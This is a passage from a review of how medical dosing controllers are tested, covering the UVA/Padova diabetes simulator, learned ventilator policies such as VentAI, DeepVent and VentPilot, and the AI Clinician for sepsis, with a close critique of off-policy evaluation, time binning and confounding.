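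Researchers call this kind of closed loop, with a glucose sensor under the skin, an artificial pancreas. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) recounts that regulators used to require tests on animals such as dogs or pigs before tests on people. Medtronic, for example, had tried its system on eight dogs and then on ten people. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, some of whom co-wrote that paper, argued that a large simulated population would show more about the differences between patients than a few animals could. Their program is the UVA/Padova simulator.

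### How the model works

The most important data came from an unrelated study of supposed "youth pills" for older people, which had measured 204 people without diabetes after a meal. An ordinary blood test shows how much glucose is in the blood but not where it came from, so the researchers put one labelled form of glucose in the food and infused two others into a vein. These tracers let them estimate separately how fast glucose arrived from the meal, how fast the body produced it and how fast the tissues used it.

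The model follows glucose through two compartments. One is the blood together with tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other is slower tissue such as muscle and fat. In words, the equation for the first is:

change in blood glucose = glucose from the meal + glucose from the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into slower tissue

In the simulator, the brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate. The liver releases less glucose as blood glucose rises, and less still, after a delay, as insulin rises. Muscle and fat use glucose faster when insulin rises, but each further increase in glucose raises that rate by less. Insulin has two compartments, the liver and the blood. Food passes through two stages in the stomach and one in the gut, and the stomach empties at a rate that depends on how full it is. The version for type 1 diabetes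 has 13 differential equations and 35 parameters.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how the simulator also imitates the equipment. Insulin from the pump passes through two stages under the skin before it reaches the blood, so a dose acts late. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind the blood, and its calibration may be off. Its random errors also tend to persist from one reading to the next, which makes the test harder because a controller can't average out a run of high readings the way it could independent errors. The paper compares the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors of one brand. About 67% of simulated readings and 69% of real ones were within 10 mg/dl of the true value, and errors above 30 mg/dl were similarly rare in both.

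A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's parameters. Diabetes simulators had existed since the 1960s, but they described an average patient, and a dose that suits the average may be dangerous for someone unusually sensitive to insulin. The UVA/Padova team drew 300 virtual patients at random, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, with weights from 28 to 119 kg.

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that in 2008 there were no reliable figures for how the parameters vary among people with type 1 diabetes. The team therefore based its simulated patients on the variation among adults without diabetes and shifted some averages, for instance by raising the liver's glucose output. It created the 200 children and adolescents by adjusting the adult values, making the children more sensitive to insulin than the adults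 and the adolescents less sensitive.

### One virtual patient, a meal and an overdose

In one of Kovatchev and colleagues' tests, a virtual patient receives 5 units of insulin and then eats 75 g of carbohydrate. Glucose from the gut starts to raise the blood level while much of the insulin is still under the skin. As the insulin arrives, the liver produces less glucose, and muscle and fat take up more. If the level gets high enough, some glucose leaves in the urine. The simulated sensor would report the changing glucose level to a controller late and with errors.

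Whether 5 units of insulin is a good dose depends on the patient. For the average virtual adult, one unit covers about 10.5 g of carbohydrate, so 5 units would cover roughly 53 g and leave glucose too high after the meal. Among the 100 virtual adults, the amount one unit covers ranges from 4.6 to 21.1 g. For the adult at the top of that range, 5 units would cover about 105 g and cause low glucose after the same meal.

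Suppose the patient is among the most insulin-sensitive 1% of the 300 simulated patients. Their glucose is steady at 110 mg/dl and they haven't eaten recently when the pump jams at its maximum rate, emptying its 300-unit insulin reservoir in two hours. The patient's glucose falls to 90 mg/dl after 27.5 minutes and to 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, after 37.5 minutes. A patient with very low insulin sensitivity takes more than two hours to reach 70.

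By 37.5 minutes, the pump has delivered about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult needs in a day. An alarm that stopped the pump at 70 mg/dl would come too late, because much of that insulin would not yet have entered the blood. The safeguard has to limit delivery, as with the fluid controllers. Nobody could run this test on a person, and running it on dogs would kill some of them. According to the review *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator runs 24 hours of closed-loop control in under two seconds, so a day for all 300 patients would take about ten minutes.

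### What the FDA accepted

*The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) dates the acceptance to 18 January 2008. On 17 April the FDA gave the Virginia group an investigational device exemption, which permits a trial of an unapproved device on people. Kovatchev and colleagues write that the agency granted it based solely on simulated tests. This account comes entirely from the simulator's developers, who had an obvious interest in the precedent.

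Before the acceptance, the team had compared how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in the virtual and real populations. They had also shown that the model reproduced glucose traces from children in clinical trials and from adults whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered. Yet Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, a Padova doctoral thesis, states that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data when the project began. The two accounts may differ over what counts as validation. Visentin gave the virtual patients the same meals and insulin as the people in a trial and compared the results, which is a more demanding test than showing that the model can produce realistic traces.

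The FDA's acceptance of the simulator allowed developers to skip animal testing and apply for a human trial. In this reference's terms, a controller could move from restricted to semi-restricted use on simulated evidence. That evidence was not enough to put it on sale, and Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. They also write that it would be premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, since the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the acceptance was further limited to simulations of a single meal.

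This distinction is often missing from later papers. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), which used virtual patients to study how the timing of training data affects learned controllers, calls the simulator FDA-approved. So does *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which tested a partly learned controller on 20 virtual patients from an open-source copy. The FDA's decision doesn't automatically extend to a copy. Also, a controller that learns by trial and error inside a simulator may find doses that work only because the simulator's model is wrong, a problem that the early fixed-rule controllers mostly did not raise.

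For its own submissions, the research consortium sensibly had a separate research centre, the Jaeb Center, run the virtual trials. Investigators sent their controller to the centre, which had a full copy of the simulator. Between March 2008 and August 2014, it evaluated 140 versions from 16 projects, about nine per project. Testing this way is cheap and quick, but each revision gave developers another chance to fit their controller to the same simulator, including its mistakes.

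Simulation later played a part in a decision about ordinary use. Cobelli lists among the simulator's applications the FDA's 2016 approval for patients to choose insulin doses from a Dexcom glucose sensor without a confirming finger-prick, though a person still made the dosing decision. A trial large enough to include the sensor's rarest errors would have been almost impossible, so researchers simulated 40,000 cases. These combined only 200 virtual physiologies with many patterns of behaviour, so they varied more in behaviour than in physiology.

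### How the predictions held up in people

The simulator reproduced at least one danger seen in people. A simulated PID controller gave too much insulin after meals and caused low glucose a few hours later, as a similar controller had done in people. Kovatchev and colleagues caution that the PID controller might have done better with different tuning. A controller that used a model to predict glucose, and had advance information about meals, generally avoided the problem.

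The team tested a predictive controller in hospitals in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) report in *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* that they designed it entirely on the 300 virtual patients, in less than six months. Twenty adults each made two 22-hour visits. On one, they chose their own doses under a physician's supervision, and on the other, the controller set their doses for 14.5 hours. With the controller, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and time in the overnight target range rose from 64% to 78%.

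This was a good result for the controller, though the trial was short and small. The trial tested the simulator less directly, because it compared automatic and ordinary dosing in the same people rather than comparing people with their simulated counterparts.

Later trials showed that the simulator had seriously underestimated how often patients would have low glucose, the harm that the animal tests were supposed to catch. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that low glucose was much more frequent in real patients under closed-loop control than in the virtual ones.

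The 2013 version made two corrections that probably explain part of the gap. The 2008 equations had left out the way insulin acts more strongly on the tissues as glucose gets low. The virtual patients had also rested at an average of about 140 mg/dl, whereas recent trials had aimed for about 120, so the simulation started about 20 mg/dl further from dangerously low glucose. The new version also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose and partly protects against a fall. Because this protection fades over years of diabetes, the team had to specify how long each virtual patient had had the disease. The simulated overdose used the older equations, so the figure of 37.5 minutes is only a rough guide.

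The researchers then checked the 2013 version against 96 meals eaten by 24 patients, and this time the frequency of low glucose matched well. But the comparison used only the virtual adults, so the adjusted virtual children and adolescents remained untested.

Both versions responded to a given meal the same way at any time of day. When Visentin fitted the model to 47 patients over three meals, it described their glucose well only if insulin sensitivity and food absorption could change between meals. Fitting known readings is also easier than predicting new ones. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version covered a full day, with changing insulin sensitivity and the early-morning rise in glucose. Visentin had derived seven daily patterns of sensitivity from a tracer study of only 20 people. By 2017, trials had been sending patients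 home with the devices for up to several weeks, although the FDA had accepted the simulator only for a single meal.

### Whether intensive care could take the same route

Viceconti and colleagues make a good case against treating animals as the natural standard. Animals differ from humans, and researchers usually have to make them ill artificially, so an animal is not a more realistic model than a simulator just because it is alive. Both should be judged by how well they predict the effect on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a review from a Cambridge group with its own simulator, points out that simulators can also produce rare faults on demand.

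But animals have organs that nobody thought to put in the model. A pig could have shown a heart struggling with too much fluid, which the Army's water-filled rig could not. A simulator can replace the animal only if its builders already know which parts of the body affect the result. The diabetes simulator's builders largely knew this for insulin.

The glucose level that the controller adjusts is also the direct cause of the short-term harm. Blood pressure is a poorer guide to harm, since a vasopressor can hold it on target while blood flow falls. Ventilation has several similar conflicts. For example, raising PEEP may improve oxygen saturation while reducing the blood returning to the heart, so a test that models only the lungs could score the change as a success.

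The tracer data would also be hard to match. They let the team check each flow of glucose separately, whereas a model fitted only to blood levels might match the total while getting the individual flows wrong. A blood-pressure model would need similar measurements of heart output, vessel tightness and fluid leakage, taken during planned changes in dose. Collecting them from 204 critically ill people would be difficult and perhaps unethical. Even diabetes researchers have trouble extending the method. According to *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance*, the equivalent simulator for type 2 diabetes drew on 51 people at an early stage of the disease and is unsuitable for advanced patients or other age and ethnic groups. The paper describes further tracer studies as very burdensome, expensive and slow.

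The response to a dose may also be harder to simulate for life support than for diabetes. Insulin reliably lowers glucose, though its effect changes over the day, which the team didn't include in the simulator until 2017. In a patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys are failing, the response to norepinephrine may change within an hour, partly because of other treatments. Staff also have less time to correct a vasopressor error, which can become dangerous in minutes. With the insulin pump jammed at full speed, even the virtual patient at the 99th percentile of insulin sensitivity took over half an hour to reach 70 mg/dl, and hospital staff can treat low glucose with sugar.

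Someone who builds heart-and-lung simulators could reply that this standard is too strict. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* already treats automatic delivery of propofol, an anaesthetic, as a problem similar to insulin dosing, because both adjust an infusion according to a series of measurements. Cardiopulmonary twins can also be fitted to individual patients, which accounts for some of the variation between them. And a simulator can replace some animal tests without predicting everything. Viceconti and colleagues recommend starting with rare failures and with conditions too rare for an adequate trial.

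The reply works for faults in the controller. If a vasopressor pump doubles its rate whenever the sensor drops out, a test on a fairly crude virtual patient will reveal it, and repeating the test in pigs adds little. The reply is a much weaker reason to skip animal tests of whether a failing heart will tolerate the dose. To replace those, a simulator would have to predict both pressure and blood flow in patients whose data weren't used to build it, including patients who got worse. The diabetes simulator had to predict only glucose, and the team published its comparison with 24 patients in 2014, six years after the FDA had accepted the simulator.

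## Learned ventilator settings tested on records and virtual patients

The first controllers to use the diabetes simulator followed rules written by engineers. For ventilators, several research groups have tried to learn the rules from past patients' records. All the systems in this section are learned and advisory. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from the same kind of records they learned from, and it is weaker than the published scores suggest.

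### Learning from recorded treatment

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. Learning by trial and error can involve thousands of bad actions, which would be unacceptable with ventilated patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from a fixed set of records.

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) describe VentAI, an early system they built to learn ventilator settings. They took 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. The state at each step was a list of 44 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action was a combination of breath volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction, each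 with seven possible ranges, for 343 possible actions. The reward at the end was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

A rule that picks an action for every state is called a policy. To find a good one, the program estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. The program starts with arbitrary values and keeps correcting them against the records. The finished policy chooses whichever action has the highest Q.

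Taking the highest estimated value causes errors when some actions are rare in the records. Suppose survival counts as +1 and death as −1. For one kind of patient, the records contain 3,000 uses of an ordinary setting, and 85% of those patients survived, so its average reward is 0.7. The records also contain 100 unusual settings, each used on three patients. All 100 are worse than the ordinary setting, with a true survival rate of 75% and a true value of 0.5. By chance, about 42 of them will have no deaths among their three patients, and so an average reward of 1.0. The program then chooses one of these over the ordinary setting. The error also spreads to earlier decisions, because every action that leads to this state gets credit for the false 1.0.

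A neural network can make this worse by assigning a high value to a setting no clinician ever used. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try the setting, get a bad result and lower the value. A program trained offline can't correct the value this way because it learns only from existing records.

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepVent, a system from McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila that learns to choose ventilator settings from patient records. It uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training when the values of actions in general are high compared with the value of the action the clinician took. This lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar settings unless the records strongly support them. It also keeps the policy close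 to what clinicians did, which leaves less room to improve on their decisions.

### Scoring a policy without treating anyone

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how well a policy would have done. The most direct approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to the outcomes of patients who happened to receive what the policy would have recommended. The number of matching patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. VentAI's data has 18 decisions over 72 hours. Even if clinicians chose the policy's setting 80% of the time, independently at each step, fewer than 2% of patients would match it throughout.

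Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches. It learns a second set of values for a policy that is already fixed:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × Q(next state, the policy's action there)

The policy's score is the average value of patients' first states. The method can join the beginning of one patient's treatment to the end of another's, which makes good use of limited data but also lets it score courses of treatment that no patient received.

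A small example shows how this can mislead. At the last decision of a stay, 1,000 patients received setting A and 800 survived, for an average reward of 0.6. Ten patients received setting B and nine survived, for an average of 0.8. But doctors chose B only for patients who looked strong, and the records don't include how a patient looked. If everyone received B, 70% would survive, and B's true value would be 0.4.

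Fitted Q-evaluation scores a policy that always chooses B at 0.8, above the clinicians' 0.6, although the policy would cause one extra death in every ten patients. If 500 of the patients who received A had come from one earlier state, the method would value that state at about 0.8 as well, even though none of those 500 received B. With a hundred times as many patients and the same habits among doctors, the estimate would be just as wrong but look more certain.

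VentAI's published cases are uncomfortably similar. Peine and colleagues describe two men, aged 46 and 82, who both died within 90 days, an outcome scored as −100. The estimated rewards under VentAI's settings were +96 and +98. On that scale, 96 means a survival probability of at least 98%. Estimates this high for two patients who died are better evidence that the estimates were inflated than that VentAI's settings would have saved them. The paper uses the cases to illustrate how VentAI adapts to a patient, and the system did change the settings more often than the clinicians had.

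The overall comparison has a similar weakness. The estimated returns were 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for clinicians, but only 15.8% of the patients died within 90 days, so their average reward before discounting was about 68. The best version of VentAI scored 93.6, which the paper calls a 42.6% improvement on the clinicians' 51.1 and a 22.6% improvement on their observed behaviour. The 42.6% is actually a difference in points. If the 22.6% is too, observed care scored about 71, and the model's low estimate for clinicians accounts for nearly half of the 42.6-point gap.

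VentAI did about as well on a second database of 25,086 ventilation periods from other hospitals, scoring 84.1. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned one hospital's practices, though the evaluation was again retrospective. Some of its advice also matched good evidence, which supports breaths of about 6 mL per kg of ideal body weight. VentAI favoured smaller breaths than the clinicians in MIMIC-III, who averaged 8.3 mL per kg. Those records date from 2001 to 2012, and Peine and colleagues acknowledge that more recent clinicians would probably be closer to VentAI.

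### What four-hour bins do to the records

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five relied on past records alone, two used a simulated environment, and three included a prospective trial on people, one of them on insulin delivery. In 43 of the 50, the researchers first resampled the data into equal intervals, as VentAI's researchers did with four-hour steps. This resampling, called binning, can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect.

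Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 10:50 and a nurse raises the insulin at 11:04. If the records are grouped into four-hour bins, both events fall in the bin from 8:00 to noon. Careful researchers pair each action with the readings from the previous bin, so that a treatment's effects can't leak into the state that supposedly prompted it. But then the nurse appears to have responded to readings taken between 4:00 and 8:00, and the extra insulin appears to have caused the jump in glucose.

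Frost and colleagues examined the effect of grouping data into four-hour bins, using the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Staff typically responded to high glucose within 14 minutes and to low glucose within 8, so binning put more than 70% of these pairs of readings and responses in the wrong order. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerous glucose, because a low reading and a high one in the same bin can average out to a normal one.

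To find out whether this matters for treatment, the researchers ran a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. A trained program acted as the clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers used a version at about 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. They then trained three algorithms on its records. One only imitated the simulated clinician, while the other two, including conservative Q-learning, were designed to do better. They trained each algorithm on the original records and on versions resampled at ten minutes, two hours and four hours, then tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients kept out of training.

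On the original records, both of the more ambitious algorithms clearly beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour bins, all three policies did worse than the clinician they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem, because on binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, so the method can work when the records are faithful. But a team that has only the binned data can't tell whether the predictions are accurate.

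This was an insulin trial, and its results may not fully apply to ventilators. Frost and colleagues point out that their virtual patients have few measurements, which could make the loss of timing more damaging than in a fuller hospital record. They also spaced the decisions at random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. But ventilator data could well be worse affected than insulin data, because oxygen saturation can fall and recover within a minute, as it did when the SOLVe researchers disconnected their pigs, and a four-hour average would hide that.

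Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) still used four-hour steps in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*. They added clinicians' written notes to the state of a ventilator policy, after removing text that staff had copied forward from earlier notes. This is a reasonable way to fill in missing information, since a note might record that a patient looked strong. The new version scored better under four methods of off-policy evaluation, including fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling. But all four used the same records in the same four-hour bins, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement among four independent tests would be.

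### Ninety-eight virtual patients

Unlike hospital records, a simulator can show the effects of settings that no clinician chose. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a ventilator policy on hospital data and tested it on simulated patients with failing lungs.

The training data covered 11,585 adults and 994,080 hours of ventilation, divided into two-hour windows. The policy set PEEP, oxygen fraction, breathing rate, the ratio of inhalation to exhalation time, and inspiratory pressure. Each setting had five to eight options, which gave 13,440 possible combinations. That is an average of about 37 windows per combination, before dividing them among different kinds of patient. Clinicians mostly use a small group of familiar settings, so many combinations must have had almost no data.

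Besides +1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death, the policy received a small reward at each step:

reward = 0.5 × (fall in APACHE-II ÷ its maximum) + 0.5 × (fall in driving pressure ÷ its maximum)

APACHE-II is a score for how ill a patient is. Driving pressure is a warning sign for lung injury, which survival alone doesn't measure. If the highest driving pressure in the data were 40 cmH₂O, lowering a patient's from 18 to 14 would earn a reward of 0.05.

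The algorithm, T-CQL, is a form of conservative Q-learning that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to process a patient's recent history. Its penalty on unfamiliar actions is supposed to grow with the network's estimated uncertainty about the patient. The idea is good, but the published formula has a flaw. Training minimizes a sum of terms, one of which is the penalty multiplied by a factor that rises with estimated uncertainty. Training can therefore reduce that term by lowering the uncertainty estimate, and no other term pushes the estimate back up. Unless the code prevents this, the extra penalty for uncertainty could shrink during training.

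Yu and colleagues also leave the current ventilator settings out of the state, reasoning that the patient's condition already reflects them. But a blood oxygen level of 70 mmHg is fairly good for a patient on 30% oxygen and bad for one on 90%, and a policy that doesn't have the oxygen setting as an input may recommend the same settings for both.

The test used a cardiopulmonary simulator that researchers have developed over many years. It divides the body into parts, including the airways, the air sacs of the lungs, the small vessels around them, the heart and larger vessels, and the tissues that use oxygen. Each part has equations that track how much gas and blood enter and leave it. The program solves the equations in order, passes each result to the next part and repeats the cycle. It also adds random variation to each patient's response.

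Yu and colleagues created 98 virtual patients by varying features such as lung stiffness, airway resistance and starting blood gases within ranges calibrated on data from Aachen University Hospital. "Virtual patients" seems more accurate than their term, "digital twins", because they describe drawing the features from ranges rather than fitting each patient to a particular person.

A policy passed if it kept blood oxygen at 60 mmHg or above, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or below, and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH₂O or below. Yu and colleagues compared T-CQL with clinicians' recorded practice, with DeepVent's method, and with BCQ, which restricts a policy to actions resembling those in the data. They also compared it with DDQN, which has no such restriction, but left DDQN out of the fitted Q-evaluation comparison because its estimated values for unfamiliar patients exceeded the maximum possible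 return.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation score | Met all three limits | Lowered driving pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| DDQN | Excluded | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

T-CQL came first on every measure, but the others ranked in the opposite order on the simulator and on the records. DeepVent looked much better than the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation but did clearly worse than they did on the virtual patients. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that retrospective evaluation is unreliable, which fits Frost and colleagues' result.

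The two columns measure different things, though, which weakens this evidence. Fitted Q-evaluation mostly estimates survival, while the simulator test checks blood gases and pressure. A policy could in principle do well on one and badly on the other without an error in either. The methods section mentions adding up the policy's reward on each virtual patient, which would have been a more direct comparison, but the results give only the rates in the table.

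T-CQL's lead over the clinicians is also small. The percentages correspond to 47 and 43 of the 98 patients. The paper's error margin of about one percentage point covers only variation between training runs, and a different set of 98 patients could easily move a rate near 48% by five points. Even the best policy broke at least one limit in more than half of the patients, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as "safety-guaranteed". Some of those patients may have had lungs so damaged that no combination of settings would meet all three limits. Searching the 13,440 combinations for each patient would have shown for how many patients the limits were achievable.

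Another problem with the comparison with clinicians is that their recorded decisions concerned other patients, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers applied them to the virtual ones. T-CQL also uses inputs such as kidney function and platelet counts, which a model of the heart and lungs wouldn't normally produce.

Still, this is a better test than another score from the same records. The simulator's equations come from physiology and its calibration from a German hospital, while the policy learned from American data, so the two are unlikely to share all their errors. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo instead built a simulator from patient records, which finds similar past cases and uses how often each change followed. Such a simulator is easier to match to hospital data, but it has few past cases to draw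 on for settings that clinicians avoided, and those are where a learned policy most needs testing.

### Why VentPilot's extra days are associations

In October 2026, researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University published VentPilot, a system that learns from past treatment and accounts for intensive care doctors' preferences. The study covered 4,296 adults. The researchers used 3,002 to develop the system, 283 to test it in Seoul and 1,011 to test it at Mayo Clinic. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, examines the study's result.

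Patients whose doctors happened to choose settings close to VentPilot's recommendations had more ventilator-free days than patients whose doctors did not, by 5.0 days in the Seoul group and 3.1 in the Mayo group. None of these patients received care guided by VentPilot. Ventilator-free days usually means days alive and off the ventilator within a 28-day period, so three to five more would be a very large benefit if the settings caused it.

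A difference of this size can arise even when the settings have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, 1,000 recover smoothly and have 20 ventilator-free days each, while the other 1,000 have a difficult course and have 10 each. Doctors treat the smooth cases in a standard way and agree with the system in 600 of them. The difficult cases require more improvisation, and doctors agree with the system in only 300. The 900 patients in the agreement group then average 16.7 ventilator-free days, and the other 1,100 average 13.6. The 3.0-day gap arises entirely because the agreement group has a larger share of patients who were easier to treat.

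The VentPilot study weighted the patients to make the groups comparable. In the example, weighting would remove the whole gap if the records fully identified the difficult cases, and only part of it if they identified them imperfectly. Bihorac notes that a doctor may choose a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. The result in a second hospital system makes a fluke less likely, but the same bias could affect both systems. Fitted Q-evaluation also scored VentPilot above the clinicians, but this separate result is measured in the study's reward units and has the weaknesses already described.

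A trial could answer the question by randomly choosing which patients' clinicians see the recommendations. This would spread difficult cases about evenly between the two groups, even if no one had recorded what made them difficult. The VentPilot paper calls for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and effect.

### IntelliLung's study in five hospitals

The EU-funded IntelliLung project has brought a learned ventilator system closer to clinical use. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Optimizing mechanical ventilation of intensive care patients with Artificial Intelligence* gives the project's budget as 5.98 million euros over five years from September 2022, with the Technical University of Dresden leading 13 international partners.

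Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the project's algorithm, which uses offline reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on ventilator-free days. It handles continuous settings directly, without first dividing them into ranges as VentAI did. Huhle, Koch and colleagues explain in *IntelliLung* that the system summarises each patient's condition every hour and recommends a ventilation mode with matching settings. A clinician can accept or reject each suggestion.

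CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report up to August 2025, states that the team had validated the algorithm on past data and begun recruiting patients at the lead hospital. The registration, as copied in Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, gives a target of 530 patients in Dresden, Genoa, Warsaw, Madrid and Sabadell, from May 2025 to December 2027. Decentrialz's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* states that by April 2026 Dresden, Warsaw and Sabadell were recruiting, but Genoa and Madrid had not started.

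This study is prospective, so the system has to cope with live data, missing readings and current practice. But it is also observational, and it mainly measures how well the staff's settings match IntelliLung's recommendations. A high match would be difficult to interpret, because a system that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without improving care, and one that recommended better settings than theirs would score lower.

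The registration doesn't state whether staff see the recommendations. If they do, the system can affect patients, and some of the agreement may come from staff following the advice. Otherwise, this is a silent-mode test and belongs to restricted use. A comparison of patient outcomes would have to come later. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's earlier report, leaves comparison with standard care to "future projects".

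The AI ventilator assistant (AVA), another system on the way to clinical testing, is for patients with sepsis and severe lung injury. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol that the PAIR Center Research Team published in December 2025, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" for it. The name suggests that clinicians would try to tell the system's decisions from human ones. That could catch absurd recommendations before they reach a patient, but passing would show only that the advice is plausible.

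### Language models and breathing support

Language models have mostly played minor roles in this work. Weng and colleagues use a small one to turn notes into numbers, and a separate policy chooses the ventilator settings. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, a language model has more influence because it adjusts recommendations on whether to use high-flow nasal oxygen or mask ventilation. It helps choose the type of support, but not the machine's pressure or oxygen settings.

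The language model adjusts recommendations from RepFlow-CFR, a learned model that estimates which of the two treatments would suit a patient better. The test used 1,261 past intensive care stays, so the adjustments affected no patient's care. Among patients for whom RepFlow-CFR recommended high-flow oxygen, 68.3% had received it. After the language model's adjustments, the figure was 91.7%. But the number of patients with no recommended treatment also rose, from 118 to 297, so some of the improvement may come from withdrawing recommendations that clinicians had disagreed with.

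Deaths and later use of invasive ventilation did not differ significantly between the recommendation groups. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, an earlier analysis of RepFlow-CFR, found that patients at two academic centres had better outcomes when their treatment agreed with the model. Its researchers, like Bihorac with VentPilot, describe this as an association and explicitly do not claim that following the model caused the better outcomes.

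## The AI Clinician: from patient records to a simulated intensive care unit

The AI Clinician is a machine-learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis, in which a severe infection makes the organs fail. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start. Researchers at Imperial College London and several American institutions published the system in 2018, three years before VentAI. Its evaluation had many of the same weaknesses as VentAI's, and critics pointed them out early. The Imperial team later tested whether doctors stop bad advice, which old records can't show.

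### The 2018 result

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the database also used for VentAI. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 states. In each state, the system could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for a total of 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. From the records, the researchers estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

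Clustering starts from random points and can give different results each time, so the team built 500 models and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They used a form of importance sampling to score it on a second database of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. The system generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the second database had received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have received one 30% of the time under its advice.

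The paper's best-known claim was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations, and rose as doses moved above or below them. Imperial's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, stated that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors". The paper had made the narrower claim that the estimated value of the system's choices was reliably higher than that of the doctors' choices.

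That estimate is hard to believe. On the paper's scale, a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, but 16.4% of those in the second database died in hospital. For it to be correct, better dosing of two familiar treatments would have had to halve the deaths. The paper notes that attempts to find new treatments for the disease had all failed over 10 to 15 years.

### What the critics found

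Some of the strongest objections predate the AI Clinician paper. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar sepsis policies on MIMIC-III to show how evaluation can go wrong.

The test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 of them had received what the learned policy recommended at every step. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Under one version of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor appeared to perform better than all the others, including the clinicians' own, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had needed neither.

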